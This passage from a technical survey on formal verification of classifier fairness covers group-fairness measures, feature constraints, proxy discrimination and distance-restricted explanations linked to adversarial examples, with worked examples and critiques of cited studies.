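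The hiring program never uses ethnicity directly, so it would pass the solver's test. Its decisions still count as discriminatory here because Remi also changes features that depend on the protected feature. In the simulation, ethnicity affects the rank of an applicant's college, and the program uses that rank.

The main test used 20 neural networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained to predict income or whether a bank's customers would open a deposit account. The filter removed at least 40% of the discriminatory decisions that testing tools had found. For one network with 45 neurons, a tool found 7,173 such cases, and 4,111 remained after filtering. The explanations were less readable than those for the short programs. Each of the 12 income networks needed more than 400 rules, with 14 to 18 conditions on average, and the rules covered between 41% and 84% of the known cases. Some rules were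 far more useful than average, such as one with five conditions that covered 70% of the cases for a network of 20 neurons.

Because Remi learns from samples, an input that matches none of its rules may still get a biased decision. An auditor can therefore use Remi's rules to decide where to look for discrimination, and the rules of Calzavara and colleagues to identify people who don't need to be checked.

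### Why group fairness needs a distribution

The bank that refused only the unemployed refused men and women at different rates although it ignored gender. A rule based on income can have the same effect. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least €30,000 a year and nobody else. It gets 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants earn enough, and in group B, 30 do.

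The model satisfies fairness through unawareness, and the only abductive explanation of each of the 200 decisions is {income}. But the bank approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

Now suppose another branch uses the same model in a town where 50 applicants from each group earn at least €30,000. The gap disappears, although the model has not changed. Group fairness depends on both the model and the population, whereas abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on the model and one input.

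Researchers measure group fairness in several ways, and the measures can disagree about the first branch:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Lowest approval rate divided by the highest; 1 is ideal | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 |
| Statistical parity | Highest approval rate minus the lowest; 0 is ideal | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.3 |
| Equalized odds | Differences in approval rates among people with the same true outcome; 0 is ideal | Depends on who would repay |

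If everyone who earns €30,000 would repay and nobody else would, the bank approves all the good borrowers in both groups and none of the bad ones. The two groups then show no difference under equalized odds but a large one under the other two measures.

The bank could equalise the approval rates by setting a lower threshold for group B. If another 30 applicants in group B earn between €20,000 and €30,000, a threshold of €20,000 would bring the group's rate to 60%. Statistical parity would improve from 0.3 to 0, but the model would fail the test of fairness through unawareness, because the decision about anyone who earns between those amounts would depend on their group.

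### Computing group measures with a solver

Ghosh, Basu and Meel, in *Justicia*, compute these measures with *stochastic satisfiability*. A stochastic query gives some of a formula's variables a probability of being true and asks how probable it is that the whole formula is true. For a variable B that is true with probability p, the solver uses the rule

Pr[Φ] = p × Pr[Φ with B true] + (1 − p) × Pr[Φ with B false]

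and applies it to one variable after another. If the formula is true exactly when the classifier approves someone, and the probabilities describe one group, the answer is that group's approval rate.

Their example is a decision tree for health insurance that uses only fitness and income. It approves fit people whose income is at least 0.29 on the example's scale, and other people whose income is at least 0.69. With F for "fit", and I and J for reaching the lower and higher income levels, the formula is (¬F ∨ I) ∧ (F ∨ J). Older people in the example tend to have higher incomes but to be less fit:

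| Age group | Pr[F] | Pr[I] | Pr[J] | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.72 |
| 40 and over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18 = 0.19 |

The tree never uses age, but it approves younger people almost four times as often. The true disparate impact is 0.26, and Justicia computed 0.25. Two earlier verifiers, FairSquare and VeriFair, computed 0.99, which would mean almost equal approval rates. Justicia was also usually faster. On decision trees for four datasets, it took 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, while VeriFair took between 1.2 and 296 seconds. FairSquare took between 4.8 and 37 seconds on three of the datasets and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the fourth, Adult.

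Justicia can check the groups one by one, but the number of groups multiplies with each added protected feature. A faster version uses the solver to find the most favoured group, meaning the combination of protected feature values that makes approval most probable. Running the same query on the negated formula identifies the least favoured group. In one example that adds gender to the rule, the approval rate is 0.46 for men and 0.43 for women.

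The faster version uses the same probabilities for every group, so it can detect only differences that arise because the model uses a protected feature. For the insurance tree, a single set of probabilities gives both age groups a rate of 0.43, which hides the disparity. The bank's income rule would also appear to treat groups equally. Detecting such gaps requires separate probabilities for each group, and in the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the running time of that version grew exponentially with the number of groups.

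Ghosh and colleagues measured disparate impact in the Adult data. It was about 0.9 across five racial groups and about 0.3 across 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. They conclude that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups face more discrimination. But part of the drop comes from dividing people into smaller groups. A group's approval rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so dividing groups further can widen the range between the highest and lowest rates but cannot narrow it.

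Justicia has also been used to test methods meant to make models fairer. One method gives some training records more weight than others. On the Adult data, with race as the protected feature, it raised the disparate impact of a logistic regression model from 0.23 to 0.85. With a decision tree, it lowered disparate impact from 0.82 to 0.60, which made the model less fair.

The solver's answer is exact for the probabilities it is given, but those probabilities are estimated from data. Ghosh and colleagues prove how many records are enough to keep the resulting error below a chosen level. Their guarantee also assumes that the records represent the people the model will make decisions about, which a proof of fairness through unawareness does not need to assume.

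### Which features cause the gap?

An auditor who finds a disparity will want to know where it comes from. Calzavara and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2022 that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's bias on a particular set of people. The insurance tree is simple enough to try this by hand, using the idea behind Shapley values. We start with the older group's approval rate and replace its fitness and income probabilities with those of the younger group, one feature at a time:

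| Order of replacement | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, then income | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Income, then fitness | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Averaged over the two orders, fitness contributes about +0.68 to the gap of 0.53, and income contributes about −0.15. The older group's higher incomes narrow the gap, and the fitness requirement accounts for more than the whole gap. An insurer that wanted to reduce the gap could start by reconsidering that requirement.

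For the bank, the same calculation attributes the whole gap of 30 percentage points to income, because income is the only feature the model uses. This agrees with the 200 individual explanations, all of which are {income}, but it also shows how large the gap is and which group it disadvantages. It does not show why incomes differ between the groups.

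## What happens when features are linked or stand in for one another?

Accounting for rules that link features can reverse a fairness verdict. A solver that ignores these rules may report bias based on people who could not exist, or accept an explanation that hides the role of a protected feature. Unprotected features can also reveal a protected one, so a model can treat men and women differently without using gender. Formal methods can detect this when the link has no exceptions and someone has supplied the right rules. Most of the work on these problems is theoretical, with small examples and a few experiments on tabular data.

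### How constraints reverse a verdict

A *constraint* is a rule that makes some combinations of feature values impossible. Some constraints come from how a dataset encodes information. For example, it may have one column for "male" and another for "female", exactly one of which is true for each person. Others come from the world, such as the rule that only employed people can be on maternity leave.

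*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, by Cooper and Bousdira, gives the example of a company that awards bonuses by the rule

(m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g)

where m means that the employee is male, f that the employee is female, and g that the employee has met their goals. The example assumes that everyone is either male or female and not both. Every possible employee therefore gets the bonus exactly when g is true, and gender makes no difference. But a solver that doesn't know the constraint can compare a man who met his goals with an employee who also met them and is neither male nor female. The rule gives a bonus only to the man, so it seems to fail the test of fairness through unawareness.

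Ignoring a constraint can also hide unfairness. An adoption agency considers whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second parent (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). The example assumes that the agency may favour parents of the child's race but may not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so only s is protected. The agency's rule is

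(s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s)

If any two of the three features are true, all three people are of the same race, so the third must be true as well. This leaves five possible cases:

| s₁ | s₂ | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |

The agency approves a couple exactly when they are the same race. Yet without the constraint, the only abductive explanation for approving the family in the last row is {s₁, s₂}, which contains no protected feature. An auditor who examined only that decision would wrongly call it fair. Checking the whole model would still expose the rule, because the first and fourth rows differ only in s.

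Cooper and Bousdira prove that the possible errors depend on which features the constraints link:

| Constraints link | What can happen if the solver ignores them |
|---|---|
| Only protected features | A fair decision can look unfair, but an unfair one cannot look fair |
| Only unprotected features | The verdict on existential fairness stays the same, but the verdict on universal fairness can change either way |
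| Protected features with unprotected ones | Both verdicts can change either way |

### Which explanations count?

Under constraints, a set X of features is sufficient for a decision if every *possible* input that agrees with the person on X gets the same class. An abductive explanation is still a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Considering only possible inputs doesn't by itself solve the adoption problem, because the decision in the last row then has two abductive explanations, {s₁, s₂} and {s}. One of them is fair, so the decision would still count as existentially fair.

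Cooper and Bousdira therefore add a rule from *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024). The rule discards an explanation if another covers all the same possible cases and at least one more. Here {s₁, s₂} covers only the last row of the table, while {s} covers the last two, so the rule discards {s₁, s₂}. The decision is unfair because its only remaining explanation is {s}. Under constraints, a decision is existentially fair if at least one remaining explanation is fair, and universally fair if all of them are.

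Another example shows why the narrower explanation should be discarded. Suppose that a company refuses a bonus to all women, and that only women can take three months of parental leave. For a woman who has taken the leave, {leave} is sufficient, because everyone who takes it is a woman and so gets no bonus. The company could cite the leave as its reason. But {gender} also covers women who have not taken leave, so it replaces {leave}. The fairness query for her decision would not detect the bias, because it changes only her gender, and the constraint rules out a man who has taken the leave.

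Auditors may still need the discarded explanations for other purposes. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved that hitting-set duality holds under constraints, but their result applies to the full list of abductive explanations. In the adoption example, the contrastive explanations are {s₁, s} and {s₂, s}, and their minimal hitting sets are {s} and {s₁, s₂}. A program given only {s} could not recover the contrastive explanations.

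### When the standards of fairness disagree

For a whole model, fairness through unawareness, existential fairness and universal fairness are equivalent if every combination of features is possible. Cooper and Bousdira prove that they are still equivalent under constraints if no constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one.

Such links matter because one step in the proof is to replace one person's protected values with another's and compare the decisions, as in the earlier proof that one explanation can expose a biased classifier. The new record must describe a possible person. It always does if no constraint links protected and unprotected features, because each set of values comes from a possible person. But a constraint that links gender to parental leave can make the new record impossible.

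In another of their examples, the standards disagree. A company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave before or after a birth, unless they work part-time and took both. Under the company's other policies, women take both periods of leave or neither, and part-time men cannot take both. The results for part-time employees are:

| Leave taken | Part-time men | Part-time women |
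|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| Before the birth only | Allowed | Impossible |
| After the birth only | Allowed | Impossible |
| Both | Impossible | Refused |

The rule never mentions gender, so it satisfies fairness through unawareness. The only part-time men and women with matching features are those who took no leave, and the company refuses them all. Yet part-time men who take leave can work from home, while part-time women never can. This difference appears in the explanations. For a part-time woman who took both periods of leave, {part-time, leave before, leave after} is sufficient for the refusal, but {gender, part-time} replaces it as an explanation because it covers every part-time woman. The decision to refuse her is therefore not existentially fair.

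Existential and universal fairness can disagree too. Suppose that the adoption agency instead approves a couple only if the child is the same race as both parents. Every decision then has a fair explanation. But {s} also explains every refusal of a mixed-race couple, because two parents of different races cannot both match the child. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice of standard to the application, but note that approving any couple with at least one matching parent would be universally fair. Other cases may have no such alternative, because if the only unprotected feature always equals the protected one, a universally fair rule has to make the same decision for everyone.

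### The account-number problem

The working-from-home rule passes the unawareness test because so few men and women are comparable. In the extreme case, adding account numbers to a dataset can hide its bias by making no two people comparable.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the same trick to prove that no dataset test can meet their four conditions and also ignore irrelevant features. By their uniqueness theorem, only their own test meets the four conditions, and it stops finding bias once enough irrelevant features have been added to make every record different.

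Constraints can cause the same problem when a model is tested. If they include a list of which client holds each account, no two possible clients share all their unprotected features, so every model satisfies fairness through unawareness, even one that refuses all women. Without the list, the solver can find the bias by comparing a woman with an imaginary man who has the same account number. Discarding narrow explanations also exposes the bias, because {gender}, which covers all the women, displaces {account number}, which covers only one client.

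### The cost of taking constraints into account

The unawareness test hardly changes. It only adds the condition that both inputs satisfy the constraints. If the constraints and the model can be written as formulas, one call to a SAT solver is enough. Cooper and Bousdira show that this problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

The tests based on explanations may be much harder. Some of them fall into classes above Π₂ᴾ, whose questions have more alternations between "for every" and "there is". A class whose name begins with Π starts with "for every", and one whose name begins with Σ starts with "there is". The table gives the known upper limits:

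| Question | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model satisfy fairness through unawareness? | co-NP | co-NP |
| Is one decision existentially fair? | co-NP | Σ₃ᴾ |
| Is one decision universally fair? | Π₂ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |
| Are all decisions existentially fair? | co-NP | Π₄ᴾ |
| Are all decisions universally fair? | co-NP | Π₃ᴾ |

The upper bounds are higher because a program must check both that a fair explanation is sufficient and that no unfair explanation displaces it. Nobody has proved that the questions about single decisions are as hard as these bounds allow. If no constraint links protected and unprotected features, the last two rows drop to co-NP, because all three standards then coincide.

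Existential fairness is easier to check when the constraints are *loose*. Constraints are loose for a person unless two conditions both hold: the person's unprotected features together imply one of their protected values, and other possible people share that value without having all the same unprotected features. In the working-from-home example, a part-time employee who took both periods of leave must be a woman, but other women don't have that combination of features, so the constraints are not loose for her. A full-time employee who took no leave could be a man or a woman, so the constraints are loose for that person.

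When the constraints are loose for someone, passing the unawareness test guarantees that the decision about them is existentially fair. Passing means the person's unprotected features guarantee the decision, so the decision has a fair explanation. Only a broader explanation that includes a protected feature could displace that explanation, and this would require the person's unprotected features to imply the protected value. An auditor therefore needs the computationally demanding check only when the constraints are not loose for someone. Testing whether constraints are loose is in Π₂ᴾ, but it doesn't involve the model, so one test is enough for every model that uses the same features.

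### Did the 2020 tests respect the encoding?

It is unclear whether the 2020 tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, which almost every boosted-tree model failed, took account of constraints. The query in their paper has no term for constraints, and the description of the experiment mentions none, although the program may have included some. For the COMPAS data, they tested five race columns separately: African American, Asian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. White defendants have no column of their own and presumably have "no" in all five, and nobody should have "yes" in more than one.

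Without a rule allowing only one race per record, the solver could compare an African American defendant with one recorded as both African American and Hispanic. Unprotected features raise a similar problem. The encoding also split the German Credit features into many yes/no columns, so the solver might have generated applicants with several loan amounts at once.

If the tests did ignore these constraints, the few passes are still valid, because adding constraints can only reduce the number of pairs that the solver can compare. Some of the failures could be false alarms. For each failure, an auditor can check whether the two records that the solver found obey the encoding. If they don't, the auditor can add the missing constraint and run the test again.

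Adding constraints can make tests of one column at a time miss bias. These tests still work for COMPAS if white defendants have "no" in every race column. Any change of race can then be made one column at a time by way of that record, so a difference in the decision must appear at one of the steps. But if a dataset has a column for every race and each person has exactly one "yes", no two possible people differ in only one race column, so every model passes every separate test. In the bonus example, a rule that gave bonuses only to men would also pass a test of either column alone, because no employee can change m without changing f. To find the bias, the auditor has to let both columns change together.

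### Proxies in a formal explanation

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, give a logical definition of a proxy, an unprotected feature that reveals a protected one. Let K be the known constraints. A feature q is a proxy for a protected feature p if there is some context Φ, which mentions neither p nor q, such that:

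- K and Φ do not determine the value of p.
- K and Φ, together with a particular value of q, do determine it.
- At least one possible person fits Φ and has that value of q.

The working-from-home example has such a proxy. In the context of part-time employees who took leave before the birth, leave after the birth is a proxy for gender. These employees may be men or women, but those who also took leave after the birth must be women. The inference fails outside this context, because a full-time man can take both periods of leave.

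Sonna and Grastien say that an explanation involves proxy discrimination if it doesn't contain the protected feature but all the possible people it covers have the same value for that feature. They count a decision as biased if each of its explanations either contains the protected feature or involves proxy discrimination.

Sonna and Grastien's definition is stricter in some cases than Cooper and Bousdira's. Suppose that a company refuses a bonus to everyone who has taken three months of parental leave, which only women can take, and gives one to everybody else. The only explanation for refusing a woman who took the leave is {leave}. {gender} is not sufficient, because other women get the bonus. Every decision is therefore universally fair under Cooper and Bousdira's definition, but the refusal is biased under Sonna and Grastien's because {leave} covers only women. To reach the same result,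 Cooper and Bousdira would have to treat the leave as protected, which they suggest doing for features such as maternity leave.

Sonna and Grastien's main example is Yahya, a male loan applicant based on the German Credit data. A single-layer neural network rates him as a good credit risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his loan, its purpose (a car) and his marital status (single), but not his gender. However, according to a rule that Sonna and Grastien learned from the data, no single woman applies for a loan to buy a car. If the rule is true, the explanation applies only to men. They conclude that Yahya got his rating primarily because of his gender.

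This conclusion is too strong. They seem to have computed the explanation without the rule. If so, the explanation guarantees a good rating to anyone with the same five values, including a woman. By their own definition, the decision is biased only if all its explanations have this defect, and they give only one.

The rule itself is also doubtful, because Hawa, another applicant in their paper, is a single woman who wants a loan for a car. The data may also be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) lists separate codes for single men and single women. But according to the corrected documentation in the repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from that code. The same error affects the other experiments on German Credit that treat sex or gender as protected.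 They can still show how a method performs on a column with that label, but they are not good evidence about how models treat men and women.

### Comparing people by aptitude

Sonna and Grastien think a biased decision can be fair. They compare people by *aptitude*, a quality that matters for the decision and does not depend on group membership. The same aptitude may look different in the data for different groups. For example, a man's ten years of unbroken employment and a woman's eight years of employment with two of parental leave might be evidence of the same reliability.

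A mapping takes an explanation that applies to one of the two groups, finds the aptitude behind it, and returns its counterpart, the explanation that expresses the same aptitude in the other group. A decision is fair if at least one of its explanations has a counterpart that leads to the same decision. To find counterparts, Sonna and Grastien divide the features into protected features, proxies, and base features, which mean the same in every group. An explanation and its counterpart must agree on the base features.

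The base features in Yahya's explanation are age, savings and loan duration. The counterpart keeps these values, changes the gender to female and the marital status to "not single", and drops the purpose of the loan. The network also gives a good rating to women who fit this description, so Sonna and Grastien call the decision about Yahya fair as well as biased. They conclude that fairness may sometimes require an explanation to include a protected feature or a proxy, because the same aptitude takes different forms in different groups.

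The method makes the strong assumptions that every aptitude occurs in both groups and that two different aptitudes never look the same within a group. Sonna and Grastien note that they could guarantee this by assuming an unlimited supply of extra features that the decision ignores, but real datasets don't have one. Someone must also supply the mapping, which cannot be checked against the data. For example, nothing in the credit records establishes that a single man who wants a car has the same aptitude as a woman who is not single. Since one favourable counterpart is enough, a lender that chose the mapping could make many decisions look fair.

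Fairness through unawareness also relies on an assumption about who is equivalent. It treats a man and a woman as equivalent when their unprotected features match, which would be wrong if a career break indicated something different about each of them. The aptitude mapping makes this assumption explicit, so people can dispute it.

### Proxies with exceptions

The logical definition of a proxy requires an inference that never fails. If 99% of the people in a certain job are women, the job is not a proxy by this definition, although a model could use it almost as effectively as gender. Statistical methods can detect such links.

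In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness Under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained models without protected features and trained a second classifier to predict gender or race from the remaining features. For the Adult income data, they also made a version without any feature whose correlation with a protected one exceeded 0.35. The table gives the results for boosted trees. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

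| Dataset | Predicted feature | Share of the larger group | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 68% | 84.6% | 0.94 |
| Adult without correlated features | Gender | 68% | 74.4% | 0.79 |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 58% | 94.5% | 0.99 |
| German Credit | Gender | 69% | 69.0% | 0.71 |

Removing the correlated features from the Adult dataset made gender harder to predict, but still predictable. The German Credit classifier was no more accurate than always guessing "male", and the gender labels in that dataset are unreliable.

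Removing features by correlation can also fail completely. Cooper and Bousdira describe a protected feature a that is true if and only if exactly one of two unprotected features, b and c, is true. If all four combinations of b and c are equally common, neither feature is correlated with a, but together they determine it. A classifier that can combine features could find this link, and so could a solver given the constraint.

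To test whether a model uses proxies, Cornacchia and colleagues took people it rejected and generated 100 altered versions of each that it would accept. They then counted how often the second classifier assigned an altered version to the other group. For a boosted-tree model on the Adult dataset, this happened for 79% of the altered women and 9% of the altered men. Without the correlated features, the figures were 80% and 11%. Women therefore usually had to become more like the men in the data to get a favourable decision.

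This is a warning sign but does not prove discrimination. If men in the data earn more, raising a woman's income makes her record look more male, even if the lender has a good reason to consider income. Cornacchia and colleagues also ranked features by how strongly changes in them correlated with changes in predicted gender. For a neural network on the reduced Adult data, the strongest correlations were for hours worked per week (0.57), level of education (0.54) and having a clerical job (−0.52). An employer might defend using any of these features, and none would be a proxy for gender in the logical sense unless a rule without exceptions linked it to gender.

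### What happens when a model loses its protected feature

Removing a protected feature before training can give a proxy more influence than it had before. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this *induced discrimination*. In their example, loan officers have set interest rates by the formula

rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's salary relative to others, and z represents race, with a positive value for white applicants and a negative value for others. The officers discriminate by race but ignore the applicant's zip code, x₂, which is positive for wealthy areas and negative for poor ones. Suppose that race has a correlation r with zip code and none with salary, and that all three variables have a mean of 0 and the same spread. A linear model trained without race then learns

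rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

The model uses zip code to recover part of the racial difference, but this also gives different rates to people whom the old formula treated alike. If r is 0.6, two white applicants with the same salary but zip code values of 1 and −1 used to pay the same rate, and now their rates differ by 1.2 points.

Grabowicz and colleagues propose training the model with race included, then averaging its output over the values of race. In the example, this gives the rate β₀ − x₁, which depends on neither race nor zip code. In a simulation, dropping the protected feature gave a related feature more influence as the correlation between them rose. Averaging kept that influence steady and produced a smaller difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. Training requires data on race, which a company may not have.

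A solver's unawareness test cannot distinguish the model trained without race from the averaged model, because neither uses race. But if a lender approves applicants whose predicted rate is below a limit, zip code may appear in explanations from the model trained without race, and never in explanations from the averaged model. An auditor who finds zip code in an explanation knows that the model uses it, but has to investigate the training data to learn whether zip code is standing in for race.

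### What if the constraints are wrong?

Cooper and Bousdira assume that someone already knows the constraints, from the encoding or from established rules in the field. Yu and colleagues show how to learn them from data. Their program does not use the model's decisions. It treats one value of a feature, such as "married", as the class to predict, uses a solver to find short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data, and repeats this for other values and features. From a few records in the Adult data, it learns that a husband is married and that a married man is a husband. The second rule also implies that a married person who is not a husband is a woman, so the relationship column is a proxy for sex among married people.

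Learned rules shorten abductive explanations because the solver has fewer inputs to consider. For boosted trees on Adult, the smallest abductive explanations fell from an average of 5.0 features to 2.8. The smallest contrastive explanations grew from 1.1 features to 2.1, because the rules excluded some of the easiest changes as impossible. Explanations computed with these rules are correct only if the rules are true.

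Yu and colleagues tested the rules on records held back from training, using 62 versions of 24 datasets. The rules were 99.1% accurate on average, so a typical rule was false for almost 1% of new records. The program found an average of more than 2,000 rules per dataset. If it applies them all at once, it treats anyone who breaks even one rule as impossible, so the rules together may exclude far more than 1% of real people.

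A false constraint can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's model refuses single women who want a car loan but approves single men who match them in every other way. If the solver treats Sonna and Grastien's rule as a constraint, it excludes all of these women as impossible, and the unawareness test finds nothing wrong. False constraints are especially likely where discrimination has already shaped the data. If the lender used to turn such women away before they applied, the records would contain none of them, and a program that learns constraints from those records would learn one that excludes them.

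The only error a false constraint can cause in the unawareness test is to make a model pass when it should fail. An auditor can therefore run the test without the learned rules first. If the model passes, it would also pass with them. If it fails, the auditor can check whether the two people the solver found could exist. In tests based on explanations, a false constraint can also make a fair decision look unfair, as may have happened to Yahya.

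Yu and colleagues also show how to find which rules an explanation relies on. The program runs the deletion algorithm on the rules instead of the features, dropping each rule the explanation doesn't need. The remaining rules are usually few enough for a person to check, and a single real exception, such as a woman like Hawa, is grounds for rejecting a rule.

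## How are explanations related to adversarial examples?

An input has an adversarial example within a given distance exactly when some contrastive explanation of the decision requires a change no larger than that distance. Programs that check robustness can therefore also compute explanations, which has extended formal explanation to larger neural networks. These explanations apply only to inputs within the chosen distance of the one explained, so changing the distance can change the reasons given for the same decision. The link also doesn't establish whether the original decision or the changed one is wrong, although on one view an input is adversarial only if the model gets it wrong.

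### Explaining a class instead of a decision

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved an early theorem of this kind. It concerns a class in general, not the decision about one person. An *absolute explanation* of a class is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input that has them. A *counterexample* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class. The college admission rule from the first section admits an applicant when E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) is true, so:

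- The absolute explanations of "admit" are {E, ¬F}, {E, G} and {E, W}.
- The counterexamples are {¬E} and {F, ¬G, ¬W}.

Each explanation must contradict each counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise some applicant could match both, and the rule would have to admit and refuse the same person. For instance, {E, G} contradicts {¬E} on the exam and {F, ¬G, ¬W} on the GPA. Each list also determines the other. The explanations are the minimal sets of values that contradict every counterexample. Here, each such set consists of E and one of ¬F, G and W, which gives the same three explanations.

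Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different class, and they use the counterexamples to find it. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has a low GPA and has worked (E, ¬F, ¬G, W). Copying {¬E} into his record changes one feature, and copying {F, ¬G, ¬W} changes two because his GPA is already low. The closest refused applicant therefore matches Greg except for having failed the exam.

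They demonstrated the theorem on neural networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6 in black-and-white images. They took one image of each digit and let only a small patch of pixels vary, 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6. The 5 had 20 explanations, each a single black pixel, and one counterexample, an all-white patch that makes the network classify the image as a 6. The results for the 6 were the reverse, with seven explanations of one white pixel each and one counterexample, an all-black patch. Because the theorem guarantees this relationship between explanations and counterexamples, and the researchers chose patches they expected to be crucial, the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not measure how robust the networks are.

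Huang and Marques-Silva point out that this result does not readily apply to explanations of single decisions. {E, G} explains admission in general but not Greg's admission, because he has a low GPA. A counterexample must also guarantee a different class, whereas a contrastive explanation requires only that some change to its features produces one. Finally, adversarial examples are usually defined using a distance, which ordinary explanations lack.

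### Explanations limited to nearby inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva's solution was to put the distance into the explanation. As before, v is the input and c its class. A set X of features is sufficient within distance ε if

∀x: [(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ∧ distance(x, v) ≤ ε] → κ(x) = c

and a set Y can change the decision within distance ε if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) ∧ distance(x, v) ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

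A *distance-restricted* abductive explanation is a minimal set of the first kind, and a distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of the second. The distance can be l₁, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the features; l∞, the size of the largest change; or l₀, the number of features that change. Ordinary explanations are the special case in which the l₀ distance may be as large as the number of features, since this rules out no input.

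An adversarial example within distance ε exists exactly when a contrastive explanation within distance ε exists. If x is an adversarial example, then changing the features on which x differs from v can change the decision within distance ε. Any minimal subset of these features that can still change the decision within that distance is a contrastive explanation. Conversely, a contrastive explanation requires an input within distance ε that gets a different class, and that input is an adversarial example. Hitting-set duality also holds for distance-restricted explanations, so a program can use each kind to find the other.

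Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate this with the three-feature classifier described earlier, which returns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. Without a distance limit, the only abductive explanation for the input (1, 1, 1) contains all three features. Within l₁ distance 1, x₁ alone is sufficient, because such small changes to x₂ and x₃ cannot alter the class.

The smallest change that flips the class is to lower x₁ to just under 0.5, so that 4x₁ falls below 2. If x₁ stays at 1, the smallest change is to raise x₂ or x₃ by just over 2, so that their sum exceeds 4.

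| l₁ distance | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | None | The empty set |
| Over 0.5, up to 2 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| Over 2 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

In the first row, the classifier is robust. No feature has to stay fixed to preserve the decision, so the empty set is sufficient. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* that this is always true when there is no adversarial example.

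### One robustness query per feature

To test whether X is sufficient within distance ε, a program has to look for an adversarial example that leaves the features in X unchanged. A robustness checker can do this, so it can replace the general solver in the deletion algorithm, which frees features one at a time and restores those that are needed. The checker must allow the user to fix chosen features. It must also report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. For the input (1, 1, 1) and l₁ distance 1, the run is:

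| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Adversarial example? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | Yes: (2, 1, 1) | Restore x₁ |
| x₂ | x₁, x₃ | No | Leave x₂ free |
| x₃ | x₁ | No | Leave x₃ free |

The algorithm makes one query per feature and returns {x₁}. Marques-Silva concludes that explaining a decision in this way is as hard as deciding robustness, except that the robustness check is repeated for each feature. Faster robustness checkers therefore also speed up explanation. The method also works for kinds of model that nobody has translated into logical formulas, if a suitable checker exists.

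When a checker runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva treat the feature being tested as if the checker had found an adversarial example, and keep it fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that it does not need. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly defines explanations in terms of what a given checker can establish. A protected feature in a minimal explanation proves that the classifier is biased, but this does not follow if the feature was kept only because a query timed out.

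Distance-restricted explanations are now common in research on neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a minimal sufficient explanation for inputs within a set distance of the one explained, and finds it by querying a checker about one feature at a time. *FAME* (2026) also covers only nearby inputs, but calls its results "abductive" or "formal" explanations. An auditor who receives a "formal explanation" of a neural network's decision should therefore ask what distance it covers.

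### How explanations change with distance

A larger distance includes more inputs. A set of features that can change the decision within a small distance can still do so within a larger one, so the number of such sets never falls as the distance grows. A set that is sufficient within one distance is also sufficient within any smaller distance, but may not be within a larger one.

Explanations are the minimal sets, and they follow neither pattern. Huang and Marques-Silva give a counterexample with two features, which Izza and colleagues spell out in full. Each feature can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The classifier returns 0 for (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 for everything else. Take the input (1, 1) and the l∞ distance:

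- Within distance 0.5, the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both features. The only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so there are two abductive explanations, {x₁} and {x₂}.
- Within distance 1, changing either feature to 0 is enough. The contrastive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂}, so the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}.

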